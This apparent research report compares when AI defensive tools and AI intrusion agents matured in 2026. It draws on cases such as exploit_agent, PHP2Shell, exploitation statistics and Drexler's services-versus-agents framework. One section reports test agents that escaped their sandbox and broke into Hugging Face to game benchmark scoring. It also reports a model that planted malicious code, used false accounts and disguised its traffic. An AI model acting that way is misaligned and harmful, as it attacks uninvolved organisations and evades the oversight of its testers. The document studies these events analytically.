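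Exploit_agent therefore worked on n-days, flaws that the software's makers had already found and fixed. Google writes that it automated the "discovery" of vulnerabilities, which here means working out what these flaws were. Strong models had often managed this in ExploitBench. The method works only against people who have not yet installed the patch, but at the median pace in Verizon's study, many people still haven't installed it weeks after its release.

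Google said attackers had used such systems "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". It said this was the first such case it had identified, so there may have been earlier ones. Some headlines made broader claims, such as TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an attack with no person involved at any stage.

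Google's sentence is only about breaking in, not the spread and theft that follow. The server held scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords, keeping control of a hacked website and removing rival attackers' tools. But a person could have run them by hand, so their presence does not show that the agents did. Sysdig's claim about JadePuffer was mainly about what happened after entry, so the two "firsts" of 2026 describe largely different parts of an intrusion.

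The results are just as uncertain. The server contained data stolen from victims, which suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not say who the victims were or how many there were. NDTV points out that Google also did not establish that any of the data was stolen using an exploit written by the system, so it could have been stolen by other means. Cybersecurity360 adds that one file showed the agents analysing the code of an add-on for WordPress, a program that runs many websites. The file does not prove that they broke into any site through the add-on.

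A configuration file contained comments in Russian, which Cybersecurity360 considers poor evidence of the operator's origin. According to one comment, the model keys were for an "exploit_agent pilot", so the operator may still have been testing the system. Google's evidence about the system's design is good because its analysts had the attacker's software and didn't have to infer the design from network traffic. The evidence establishes that someone built a system to go from patch to attack without a person's approval, but how often it succeeded is unknown.

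Google is partly responsible for the headlines. NDTV quotes the company as announcing that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", and notes that the company promoted its own defensive products, including CodeMender, alongside the findings. But Google also wrote that agent toolkits "trade stealth for velocity", because agents that run unchecked generate a lot of traffic and leave recognisable traces in their code. The messy attack on DIVD fits this description. The FBI agreed that ARTEX is noisy but warned that its speed leaves defenders little time to coordinate a response. Google expects later tools to be quieter.

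### Agents that left their tests

AI agents carried out some of the year's most capable intrusions without a criminal directing them. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on the ExploitGym benchmark, with its usual safety filters switched off to measure what the models could do. The agents found an unknown flaw in the software that restricted their internet access, used it to reach the open internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that Hugging Face recovered traces of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The agents gained administrator rights over several groups of Hugging Face's internal servers.

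OpenAI and Hugging Face both concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated separately in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that the attack was aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, and less at stealing the answers. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so this is the clearest case of an intrusion without human direction.

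Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches by models under test. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three Anthropic models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and that one of the models had made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* describes another case at the UK AI Security Institute. A Mythos model with legitimate internet access tried to insert malicious code into an outside developer's project, used false accounts to reassure the developer and e-mailed malware to two people. The institute noticed because the model was disguising its traffic. Some of the model's safeguards also kept it from hacking more extensively.

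These accidents are strong evidence of what the agents could do. The targets were real, the companies had strong reasons not to disclose what happened, and investigators had the agents' own records, which they rarely get after a crime. But the accidents don't provide evidence that criminals were doing the same. The testers had supplied some of the strongest models available and ample computing power, and in OpenAI's case had removed the filters that ordinary customers face. ARTEX's users mostly ran cheap models. A criminal also has to choose a victim worth robbing, turn the break-in into money and avoid arrest, none of which the test agents were trying to do.

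### Where intrusion agents stood in late November 2026

| Stage | State | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Works in a test | Reached in April 2026 | Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network |
| Has worked on a real target | Reached in July 2026 | Hugging Face in July, and DIVD in September for a deliberate attack |
| Is in routine use | Reached by autumn 2026 where a person names the target | The FBI's alert and the warnings of four European agencies |
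| Has a measurable effect on security at large | Not shown by these cases | A list of incidents cannot show how break-ins changed overall |

The dates in the second row are for agents with little or no human direction. Supervised agents had reached that stage in 2025. JadePuffer may have reached it before the Hugging Face incident, but neither its victim nor a second investigator is known to have confirmed Sysdig's account.

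The third row depends most on judgement. *AI agenten bij Vlaamse gemeenten en het DIVD* (Lahousse, 2026) reports that the British, German, Swiss and Italian cybersecurity agencies all warned in the week to 27 November about attacks in which agents do most of the work. The NCSC, which in July had expected fully autonomous attacks soon, now saw a clear rise in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. Together with the four operations in iAfrica's list and the hundreds of agents in the PaperCut attacks, this evidence is enough to call the use of such agents regular among some criminals and spies.

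This does not make autonomous intrusions the usual way to break in. Campus Technology cites a finding by the security firm HiddenLayer that autonomous agents account for about one in eight reported AI-related breaches, but that figure leaves out breaches that don't involve AI. Lahousse thinks attackers have become faster and cheaper, not cleverer, and still get in mostly through passwords, administration pages and known flaws. Attacks that go from a new patch to a break-in without human involvement are at an earlier stage, since the main example is exploit_agent and its successes have not been counted.

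## Whether defenders obtained a head start

By late November 2026 both kinds of AI were in routine use in at least some places, so their dates can be compared stage by stage. The table gives the earliest date the evidence supports for each side, with separate rows for finding and patching flaws where these matured at different times.

| Stage | Defence | Intrusion by AI agents | Defence's lead in months |
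|---|---|---|---|
| Test: finding and patching by any method | August 2016 | April 2026 | 116 |
| Test: finding and patching with language models | August 2024 | April 2026 | 20 |
| Real software or target: finding | October 2024 | June 2025 under human direction, July 2026 with little or none | 8 or 21 |
| Real software or target: patching | Between April and October 2025 | The same two dates | −4 to 2, or 9 to 15 |
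| Routine use: finding | October 2025 | September 2026 | 11 |
| Routine use: patching | May 2026 | September 2026 | 4 |
| Measurable effect on security at large | Not shown | Not shown | None |

Most of these pairings are open to dispute. The 116-month figure depends on treating the 2016 contest as a test of defence, but its systems also attacked one another's programs, so one could date automated exploitation to the same event. The intrusion column starts in 2026 because the contest systems did not have to find their way through a network.

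The 20-month lead compares the combined results of nearly 40 systems in the 2024 semifinal with a single model's takeover of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network. Counting instead from August 2025, when Team Atlanta's system found and patched dozens of flaws by itself, the lead is eight months.

Whether defenders had a head start in patching real software depends on how much human help the comparison allows. Google's researchers read every CodeMender patch before sending it out, so the fair comparison is with AI that carries out intrusions under human direction, which arrived at about the same time. Defenders lead by 9 to 15 months only if one compares a supervised repair system with an unsupervised intrusion system.

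The dates for routine use are the least reliable. The date for defenders, October 2025, is when OpenAI disclosed that its bug-finding agent had already been running for months, and it is based on use at a few companies. The date for attackers, September 2026, is when European agencies began to see a clear rise in AI-assisted attacks, but criminals may well have started earlier. The table again has no row for installation, because nobody has shown an AI system that does it for real organisations.

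The longest well-supported leads are in finding flaws, which attackers can do with the same tools. A lead of 11 or 20 months therefore does not mean that defenders had that long to make anyone safer.

### From a lead to usable time

An earlier date helps defenders only if they can finish repairs in the interval. Let $G$ be the time between the day defenders get a capability and the day attackers get an equal one. The usable head start $U$ is what remains after defenders have found a flaw, patched it and installed the patch:

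$$U = G - (t_{\text{find}} + t_{\text{patch}} + t_{\text{install}})$$

If $U$ is negative, attackers have the capability while the flaw is still open.

Project Glasswing's partners got Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days later, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, 63 days after the partners got access. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, and Verizon put the median time to install patches at 43 days. Together these come to 57 days, not counting the time spent searching for the flaw, checking the report and ranking it against others.

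| When attackers get an equal model | Gap in days | Left after 57 days of repair |
|---|---|---|
| With GPT-5.5, on 23 April | 16 | −41 |
| With Claude Fable 5, on 9 June | 63 | 6 |
| With an open-weight model four months behind, on 7 August | 122 | 65 |
| With an open-weight model seven months behind, on 7 November | 214 | 157 |

The first two rows assume that a criminal can use a released model at full strength. That is too pessimistic, since OpenAI's usual filters stopped GPT-5.5 completely in ExploitGym, and GPT-5.5 was worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits. The last two rows assume that attackers wait for a model they can run without filters, and use the lag of four to seven months that the UK institute measured in July for earlier models. That lag may not hold for this one. Some attackers also get around filters or steal other people's access, so the true date probably varies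 by attacker.

Adding 14 and 43 also gives only a rough estimate. The 14 is an average that leaves out flaws that were still unpatched, and the 43 is a median, so half of the organisations took longer. Adding an average from one group to a median from another does not give a typical time for anyone. The calculation also starts every repair on 7 April, when most of the flaws had not yet been found. An error in the opposite direction is that it assumes attackers need no time to write an exploit and pick a victim.

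The result depends a good deal on the software. If a maintainer takes the full 90 days of coordinated disclosure instead of two weeks, repair takes 133 days and only the last row stays positive. Mozilla released its 271 Firefox fixes in the same week as GPT-5.5, and browsers can update themselves overnight, so Firefox users got a head start even under the harshest assumption about attackers. The hypothetical hospital that waited until September to update its image server would have been too late in every row but the last.

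### PHP2Shell: found in August, attacked in October

Defenders can find a problem first and still run out of time, as happened with PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP. Researchers found the flaws in August 2026, two years after PHP's developers had seen the first signs of them, and they became public in October.

@IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026) reconstructs the history from PHP's own account. While fixing problems found in an outside security audit in 2024, a developer noticed that something could go wrong when PHP ran out of memory. Nobody knew how to exploit the flaw. Each proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or forcing add-on makers to change their code, and the developers could not agree on one. ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation,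 which pays for much of the work, has since admitted to a "structural failure" in how it made decisions and assigned people.

On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began a new audit at the foundation's request, using OpenAI's tools. Twelve days later one of its researchers reported a way to run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security firm Wiz reported another route on 24 August. AI helped with the discovery but did not make it alone. A consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* says a person decided where to look, building on the earlier bug.

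From 11 August, the repair was the project's top priority. It still took ten weeks because the flaws were in how PHP handles memory and errors, which everything else depends on.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event | Days since the first report |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the flaw | 0 |
| 17 October | Somebody tries to exploit it on an Amazon decoy server | 67 |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers leak | 70 |
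| 21 October, from about 02:00 | Several more attempts reach Amazon's decoys | 71 |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The firm Chainguard publishes software with the fix too early | 71 |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches, a day ahead of plan | 71 |
| 23 October | The attacks behind the first reported break-ins begin | 73 |

The two most important dates come from the organisations concerned. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) contains the advisory and the fixed versions of 21 October. Moses, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, reported the 17 October attempt. His team found it afterwards in the records of servers that Amazon leaves exposed so that it can watch attackers.

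Defenders had 67 days between the report and the first known attempt, but they needed 71 to produce a patch. The formula therefore gives a usable head start of −4 days before counting installation time, and −47 days with Verizon's median installation time included.

Nobody has explained how the person behind the attempt knew about the flaws. The leaked numbers, Calif's accidentally published demonstration video and Chainguard's mistake all came after the attempt. Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* points out that there is also no evidence that AI was responsible. The attacker may have found the flaw independently or learned of it from one of the many people who knew. PHP had given the patches to Linux distributors and other suppliers in advance, which speeds up installation once the flaws are public but also makes a leak more likely.

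### Millions of attempts and few confirmed break-ins

Attacks rose within minutes of the release. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, who counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release and tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it. The number reached the hundreds of thousands within two hours and later the millions.

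Few of these attempts seem to have succeeded. About three weeks after the release, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Taking over a server requires getting past the random placement of code in memory, which is hard to do remotely. A researcher quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) said most of the public exploits, many of them written with AI, did not work reliably on real systems. Moses argues that AI lets attackers go from a patch to a working exploit in hours or even minutes, according to DonanımHaber's *PHP açıklarına yönelik saldırıların günler önce başladığı ortaya çıktı*. PHP2Shell is good evidence that attackers can make attempts that quickly, but weaker evidence that they can succeed that quickly.

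The exceptions were serious. The security firm Dream says that Chinese attackers breached 25 servers, including some at organisations linked to the US government, in attacks that began on 23 October. According to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026), the targets were firewalls with an outdated operating system, and the attackers combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw that had been public since May. If these were the first successful attacks, an organisation that updated within two days would have stayed ahead of them. More break-ins may come to light, since victims often confirm them only weeks or months later, as an expert told Information Age for *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*.

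Two days was far too short for most defenders. Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* cites the internet-scanning service Censys, which counted more than 34.4 million PHP installations still vulnerable on 23 October. Some organisations gained time by switching their websites off, including London's Metropolitan Police and the Australian cyber agency, whose site carried its advice on the flaw. That works, but the public loses the service while the site is down.

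OpenAI presents the case as an example of what it calls the "Defender's Window", the period in which defenders can use the strongest models before attackers have them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) objects that without AI, perhaps nobody would have found a way to exploit the flaws, and they would have stayed harmless. But they seem unlikely to have stayed harmless for long. Calif and OpenAI separately found the same cause on the same day, and Wiz found another route in only five days of its own research. Attackers with similar models would probably have found a way to exploit the flaws too, and they would not have told PHP.

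### PaperCut and WordPress

In the PHP2Shell case, somebody attacked before a patch existed. In August 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in PaperCut, a program schools and offices use to manage printers, within days of its maker releasing a fix. The campaign involved hundreds of AI agents. An organisation patching at Verizon's median pace would have finished more than a month after the attacks began, so it would have been exposed regardless of who found the flaw first or how good the patch was.

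Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* describes how a researcher at the firm Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to help find a way to take over an ordinary WordPress site without a password. WordPress released patches on 17 July and forced affected sites to install them automatically, so site owners did not have to learn of the flaw or install the patches themselves.

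Even here, protection depended partly on whether users paid. *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), by Wordfence, which sells firewalls for WordPress sites, reports that paying customers got a rule to block the attack on the day of the patch, while users of the free version had to wait until 16 August. Anyone who used the free firewall and had turned off automatic updates was open to attack for 30 days.

### Two counts of exploited flaws that seem to disagree

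Single cases cannot show whether attackers are gaining overall. Two large counts from 2026 address that question and seem to give opposite answers.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity's (2026) report for VulnCheck, offers reassuring evidence. Of 1,061 published vulnerabilities found with the help of AI, attackers were known to have exploited 14 by the end of June. That is 1.3%, close to the general rate of 1.4%. The number of newly published flaws rose by 45% from the previous half-year, but the number newly known to be exploited rose by only 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost exactly as many as in earlier periods.

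In *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Google reportedly counted 22 zero-days in use by attackers in August, compared with a monthly average of 8 in 2025.

Both can be right because they concern different flaws. Garrity's 1,061 are flaws for which somebody took public credit, so nearly all were found by people who wanted them fixed. His figure shows what happens after defenders publish. It leaves out flaws that attackers find with AI, because attackers do not take credit for them. Zero-days are flaws that attackers reached before there was a patch, so Google's count is the better measure of whether attackers or defenders are finding flaws first. But it does not show how many of the 22 flaws the attackers had found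 with AI.

The data also cover different periods. Garrity's end in June, before the FBI saw attackers using the ARTEX toolkit and before open-weight models had caught up with those of the spring. Google's high figure is for August alone, which may turn out to be exceptional, because investigators often find zero-days in groups when one investigation exposes everything an attacker was using.

Because so many flaws are published, Garrity's ratio can also hide a substantial rise in exploitation. The half-year's rate of 1.4% implies roughly 35,000 published flaws. Fourteen extra zero-days a month for six months would add 84 exploited flaws and raise that rate by about 0.2 percentage points. A change that small would be easy to miss, even though the extra zero-days would do noticeable harm to their victims.

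His comparison of 1.3% with 1.4% is also less reliable than it looks, because the two percentages are calculated differently. The first is the share of a fixed group of flaws that attackers have used. The second divides all flaws newly known to be exploited, many of them years old, by the number published in the same six months. A closer match for a group of mostly recent flaws might be the 200 that attackers used within a month, about 0.6% of those published. By that standard, attackers used AI-found flaws about twice as often as others, perhaps because researchers point expensive models at popular software. But the 1.3% is based on only 14 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%. The data rule out little beyond widespread attacks on AI-found flaws in early 2026.

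### Why one average is minus seven days and another is 80

Published figures for time to exploit differ by most of a year. Mandiant alone has published both a positive figure and a negative one.

| Whose figure | Flaws covered | Measure | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Disclosed in 2023 | Average | 5 |
| Mandiant | Exploited in 2025 | Average | −7 |
| Garrity | Newly known to be exploited in 2025 | Median | 120 |
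| Garrity | Newly known to be exploited in January to June 2026 | Median | 80 |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Exploited only after disclosure | Median | 298 |

Mandiant's first number describes 2023 and its second is an estimate for 2025, so they conflict only if quoted without the year. The change between them is 12 days in two years. Neither number can show an effect of the 2026 models.

A few flaws that attackers exploited secretly for months before a patch can greatly lower the average, so −7 also does not mean that most organisations had no time to patch. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after their patches and a tenth 160 days before its patch. The average is −7 days, even though organisations had ten days to patch nine of the ten flaws.

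This does not affect a median, which is one reason Garrity's figures are so much higher. Another is that he counts every flaw with evidence of use, including old ones that attackers only start using late, while Mandiant relies heavily on its own investigations. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of his report, gives the spread for 495 flaws.

| First known use in an attack | Flaws | Share |
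|---|---|---|
| Before, on or within a day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year after | 148 | 30% |

For almost a quarter of these flaws, installing patches quickly could not have prevented the first attacks. For more than 60%, owners had at least a month to install the patch before the first attacks, and for nearly a third they had more than a year. The median fell from 120 to 80 days, which gives owners less time but is still longer than the 43 days a typical organisation needs. Most victims of these flaws were therefore probably slower than the typical organisation, or had never planned to install the patch.

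### Why more searching might help attackers first and defenders later

The evidence so far covers only the first months of cheap, capable flaw-finding, and there is reason to expect a different balance later. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the growth favours attack at first and defence later in some kinds of conflict, including cyberattacks. The argument applies to AI because AI makes searching for flaws cheaper for both sides, which has much the same effect as a larger budget.

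A simplified version of the idea fits in one line. Suppose a program has $N$ flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability $p$. An attacker can use the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed, and the expected number of those is:

$$N\,p\,(1-p)$$

When $p$ is close to zero, attackers find almost nothing. As $p$ rises, they find more flaws, and the defender still misses most of them. The expected number of flaws that attackers find and the defender misses peaks at $p = 0.5$. Beyond that point, the defender has already removed a growing share of the flaws that attackers find, and at $p = 1$ none are left. In a program with 100 flaws, the expected number is 9 when each side finds a tenth of them, 25 when each finds half, and 9 again when each finds nine tenths.

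An intruder often needs only one flaw, which makes the later stage harder to reach. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 99% of them, the attacker still has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. With ten flaws, the chance is under 10%. Defenders of large, old programs would therefore have to find nearly every flaw before they felt much relief.

### A finite stock of flaws

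The argument depends on the flaws running out. Results from curl are some evidence that they can, since Anthropic's scanner found only five minor vulnerabilities there after earlier AI tools had led to hundreds of fixes.

But the stock of findable flaws depends on the model doing the searching. Mythos Preview found 271 more vulnerabilities in Firefox after Claude Opus 4.6 had already searched parts of it. A better model finds flaws that earlier models could not, so $p$ can fall again for a defender who keeps using last year's model while attackers move to this year's.

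PHP seems much further than curl from running out of flaws to find. Less than a month after the emergency patches, the project released another set. According to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*, the newest version fixes 18 catalogued vulnerabilities and more than 100 other bugs. PHP's developers consider some of the flaws as dangerous as PHP2Shell. The fixes can be read as progress, since they leave attackers fewer flaws to exploit, but everyone who had just updated in a hurry had to update again.

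### Patches that people install

The simple formula assumes that a flaw is gone once the defender finds it. In practice it is gone only from machines with the patch. If $s$ is the share of machines that have it, the expected number of flaws an attacker can use against a machine becomes:

$$N\,p\,(1-s\,p)$$

The peak moves to $p = 1/(2s)$, where $s$ is the share of machines patched. If every machine is patched, the peak is at 0.5, as before. If 80% are patched, it is at 0.625, and even a perfect search leaves a fifth of the flaws usable. If half or fewer are patched, there is no peak, so more searching by both sides always helps attackers. These figures are still too favorable to defenders, because a released patch can reveal a flaw that attackers had not found themselves.

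For PHP, the share may well be below half. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026) reports that nearly 73% of PHP installations ran versions that were no longer supported. The project released minimal fixes for three old versions in October, and some Linux distributors maintain their own, so more than 27% of machines could get a patch. But people running a version abandoned years ago are not very likely to look for one.

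### Few new flaws

Developers also keep adding code, which brings new flaws. If $r$ new flaws appear each month and each stays open for $T$ months before it is found and a patch is written and installed, the number open at any time settles at about $r \times T$. Ten new flaws a month that each last six months leave 60 open, while cutting that time to one month leaves ten. The number never reaches zero, but defenders can keep it small by fixing flaws faster or introducing fewer.

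In the November PHP release, for example, two of the most severe flaws affected only version 8.5, the newest branch, so recent changes probably introduced them. If AI lets programmers write code faster, $r$ will also grow unless each line contains fewer errors. But the same models can check each change before release, when defenders have their clearest advantage because attackers usually cannot see the code yet.

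### The case for a lasting advantage, and the case against

Those who expect defenders to gain the advantage can point to flaws caught before release. Such a flaw, like the one Big Sleep found in SQLite in 2024, leaves users with no fix to install and gives attackers nothing to study. Developers can run this kind of search on every change, with the full source code and knowledge of what the program is for. They can also remove whole types of flaw at once, as Google did when it added memory checks to an image library. On this view, the backlog of 2026 comes from clearing out decades of old mistakes and will not recur. The exploitation data partly support this view, since early attacks did not grow with the number of published flaws. Garrity concludes that, for now, access to the strongest models does more to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws before its makers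 do. PHP2Shell also fits his view, because flaws in the language behind most websites led to few confirmed break-ins in the first weeks.

The argument against a head start for defenders begins with machines that nobody updates. Finding more flaws does not protect these machines, and every new patch shows attackers another flaw to try on them. AI agents make it easier to try each flaw on thousands of systems, including those previously too small to interest a human intruder. Maintainers are also scarce. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, and it knew of the first signs of PHP2Shell for two years without managing to fix them. Attackers can also get in without a software flaw, for example by phoning a help desk and deceiving its staff.

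As of November 2026, the evidence better supports the second case, though the first describes what well-run projects have begun to do. Garfinkel and Dafoe's turning point will probably come at different times for different software. Firefox, which has paid developers, early access to strong models and automatic updates, may already be close to it, while a forgotten, outdated firewall that runs PHP will not reach it until someone replaces the firewall.

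## What the record shows about bounded services and autonomous agents

The dates also bear on Drexler's idea that AI would come as bounded services before anyone built powerful general agents. Someone who wants to use the cyber record as evidence for it needs three premises:

1. The AI tools that defenders used were bounded services.
2. Those tools matured before autonomous offensive agents did.
3. Other fields can expect the same order.

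If all three premises hold, people in other fields will have useful AI services for a while before anyone has dangerous agents. The first two depend heavily on how "agent" and "mature" are defined. The third depends on why cybersecurity developed in the order it did.

### What Drexler said about order and defence

Drexler was more careful about order than this argument is. In one heading, he writes that broad services at a superintelligent level "will (or readily could) precede" agents at that level. Because of the words in brackets, the claim can hold even if people build the agents first, as long as they could readily have built the services before them. He gave no date, and in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that his work is "not an exercise in prediction", so the record cannot confirm or refute a forecast of his.

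His ideas about defence do depend on the order. Writing mainly about physical security, he proposed to begin with exercises between AI attackers and AI defenders. The simulations would make generous assumptions about what attackers can do and give the defenders a very large advantage in resources. The defences that did well would then go into "anticipatory deployment". Another of his headings is "Unopposed preparation enables strong defensive capabilities".

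Cybersecurity defenders always faced human criminals and spies, who could rent many of the same models. Some defenders, such as Glasswing's participants, had far more resources than the typical ARTEX user, but those resources did little to relieve the shortage of people to judge reports and install patches. The same shortage could arise in any field where people have to approve or carry out repairs.

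### A general model in a narrow job

The systems in DARPA's 2025 final fit the first premise well because they had set tasks and fixed budgets. Big Sleep fits it less well because it chose which functions to read and rewrote its own test when the first version failed. Mythos Preview is a general model that can both search Firefox for flaws and take over a simulated company network.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's 2019 report on comprehensive AI services (CAIS), argues that he neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad material and then adapt to many tasks. Its author had understood the report to mean that developers would train a separate model from scratch for every task in the economy. In his 2023 review, Drexler acknowledged the shift to foundation models but drew a different lesson: "Generality facilitates specialization."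 Developers can fit a general model to a narrow job with some extra training or just suitable instructions.

Help Net Security's *OpenHack* (2026) describes a free bug-finding workflow from the Dutch security firm Hadrian. General coding agents such as Claude Code carry it out one stage at a time. Some agents look for parts of a program that need review, and another turns these into specific scenarios. Specialist agents for 12 families of flaw then try to prove or reject each scenario. Another agent sorts the verified results, and a person approves each move to the next stage. Hadrian's chief executive says the workflow proves that security teams don't need Mythos to find critical flaws, though the article gives no success rate.

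Drexler would probably reply that an agent with a bounded task is still a service. His 2019 report already counted "stable, task-focused agents" as services, and in a 2018 talk he called agents "useful products of diverse kinds for providing diverse services". By this standard, Big Sleep is a service, and so is Mythos Preview when Mozilla uses it to scan Firefox.

The reply saves the first premise but makes the second much harder to test, because many intrusions are also bounded tasks. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* contrasts a service with an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period. A criminal who tells an AI system to break into one company and copy its customer data has set a task with a clear end.

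PentAGI, a free penetration-testing program, resembles the structure Drexler recommends, in which planners divide a large job into bounded tasks for specialised systems. According to Help Net Security's *PentAGI* (2026), one agent receives the goal and coordinates three others, which gather information, plan the attack and run commands inside isolated containers. TechRadar reports that from August to early October 2026, one attacker used a customised version of PentAGI to probe many Asian organisations for weaknesses.

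| What "agent" means | Defensive tools | Intrusion systems | What the dates show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system that chooses its own steps | Many are agents, beginning with Big Sleep in 2024 | Most are agents, beginning with GTG-2002 in 2025 | Agents appeared on both sides within a year |
| A system with open-ended goals and no time limit | None of those described here | None clearly established | Services came first on both sides |

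Under the first meaning, the argument's first premise does not hold. Under the second, Drexler's order has held so far, but it gives defenders no protected period, because services carried out the break-ins of 2025 and 2026.

Attackers also divided the work much as Drexler expected responsible users to. He argued that people would let AI make fast tactical choices but keep the strategic decisions. In the GTG-1002 operation, people chose the victims and approved the thefts, while Claude did most of the rest. Drexler's report listed empowering bad actors among the risks of AI services, and in 2023 he expected "misaligned humans" to be the dominant threat. The deliberate attacks of 2026 were threats of that kind.

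In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had given its agents a bounded task, a benchmark, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face while working on it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that the two companies described the same intrusion in disclosures five days apart. In his later essay, Drexler writes that bounded tasks "don't engender convergent instrumental goals", meaning subgoals, such as gaining resources, that help with almost any aim. He also lists specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its instructions in an unintended way, among the real risks, and treats it as an engineering and governance problem. The break-in may belong in that category, but it shows that a bounded task doesn't keep an agent's actions bounded unless the limits on what the agent can reach also hold.

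### How mature the services have to be

It is true that repair tools passed a test first, but the second premise is well supported only in that sense, which helps defenders least. Drexler's plan for defence needs deployment, which corresponds to routine use and must include installed patches. At that stage, defenders led by less than a year in finding and patching flaws and had no lead in installing patches.

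It also assumes that defence uses services and attack uses agents, but some attack tools are bounded too. exploit_agent, the system Google found in November, is a narrow pipeline that turns a released patch into an attack. In 2016 Mayhem was already performing the bounded task of turning compiled programs into exploits. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* adds that the attacker behind the AI-built zero-day exploit of May 2026 planned to use it widely, and that Google's discovery of the flaw may have prevented this. An attacker who gets such an exploit from a model does not need an autonomous agent to use it.

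Other attackers gave their agents more freedom. The security company Palo Alto Networks describes a campaign in which the target's restrictive settings blocked the first attempts. The agent then searched on its own for known critical flaws, surveyed ten families of products and moved on to more valuable vulnerabilities. The campaign had limited impact, so it is not evidence that more independent agents were yet more successful.

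A tool built for defenders can also benefit attackers. HexStrike AI, released in July 2025, directs more than 150 security tools, and its creator said he had built it "to empower defenders". Cybernews' *Cybercrime revolutionized with an AI “brain” that unleashes automated cyberattack mayhem* reports that attackers were discussing successful uses of it on an underground forum within 12 hours after three flaws in Citrix products were disclosed. Forum posts are weak evidence of real break-ins, but they show how quickly attackers took an interest.

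### Why skills with a cheap check came early

A better explanation of the order may be how cheaply a machine can tell success from failure. A model that is usually wrong can still be useful if software discards its failures. Let $g$ be the cost of an attempt, $r$ the cost of having an expert review it, and $q$ the share of attempts that succeed. Without an automatic check, each good result costs on average

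$$\frac{g+r}{q}$$

With a reliable check that costs $c$ per attempt, the expert reads only the results that pass, and the cost becomes

$$\frac{g+c}{q}+r$$

In the surviving logs of Atlantis, the winner of DARPA's 2025 final, 118 of 1,003 candidate proofs (about 12%) passed verification. At half an hour per proof, an expert would need about 500 hours to read all the candidates and 59 hours to read the ones that passed.

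| Skill | What a machine can check | What remains open | State by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a memory flaw | Whether the program crashes | Whether the flaw matters | Routine at some companies |
| Writing an exploit | Whether it gains forbidden access on a test copy | Whether it works on the victim's system | Strong in tests, with some real uses |
| Writing a patch | Whether the crash is gone and the tests pass | Whether the program still does what it should | In use, mostly with human review |
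| Judging severity | Very little | What the program's makers promise its users | Poor |
| Staying unnoticed | Very little before the attack | What the victim's staff and tools will notice | Poor |

Exploit writing also has an automatic check, which helps explain why it did not lag far behind finding flaws. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues packaged each flaw in a reproducible environment, so an agent can try an exploit repeatedly without alerting anyone. In a real intrusion, an agent can check immediately whether a stolen password works, but not whether the login has set off an alarm. Google described agents that "trade stealth for velocity", which is roughly what one would expect from systems that get quick feedback on access and hardly any on detection.

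*The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a researcher's post from spring 2026, describes the effect of such feedback. In 2025 people mostly asked a chatbot to read a file and write a vulnerability report, and the reports usually described flaws that nobody could reproduce. Agents that can run their own code improve an exploit step by step until it works. The models also got better over the same months, so feedback doesn't account for all of the improvement.

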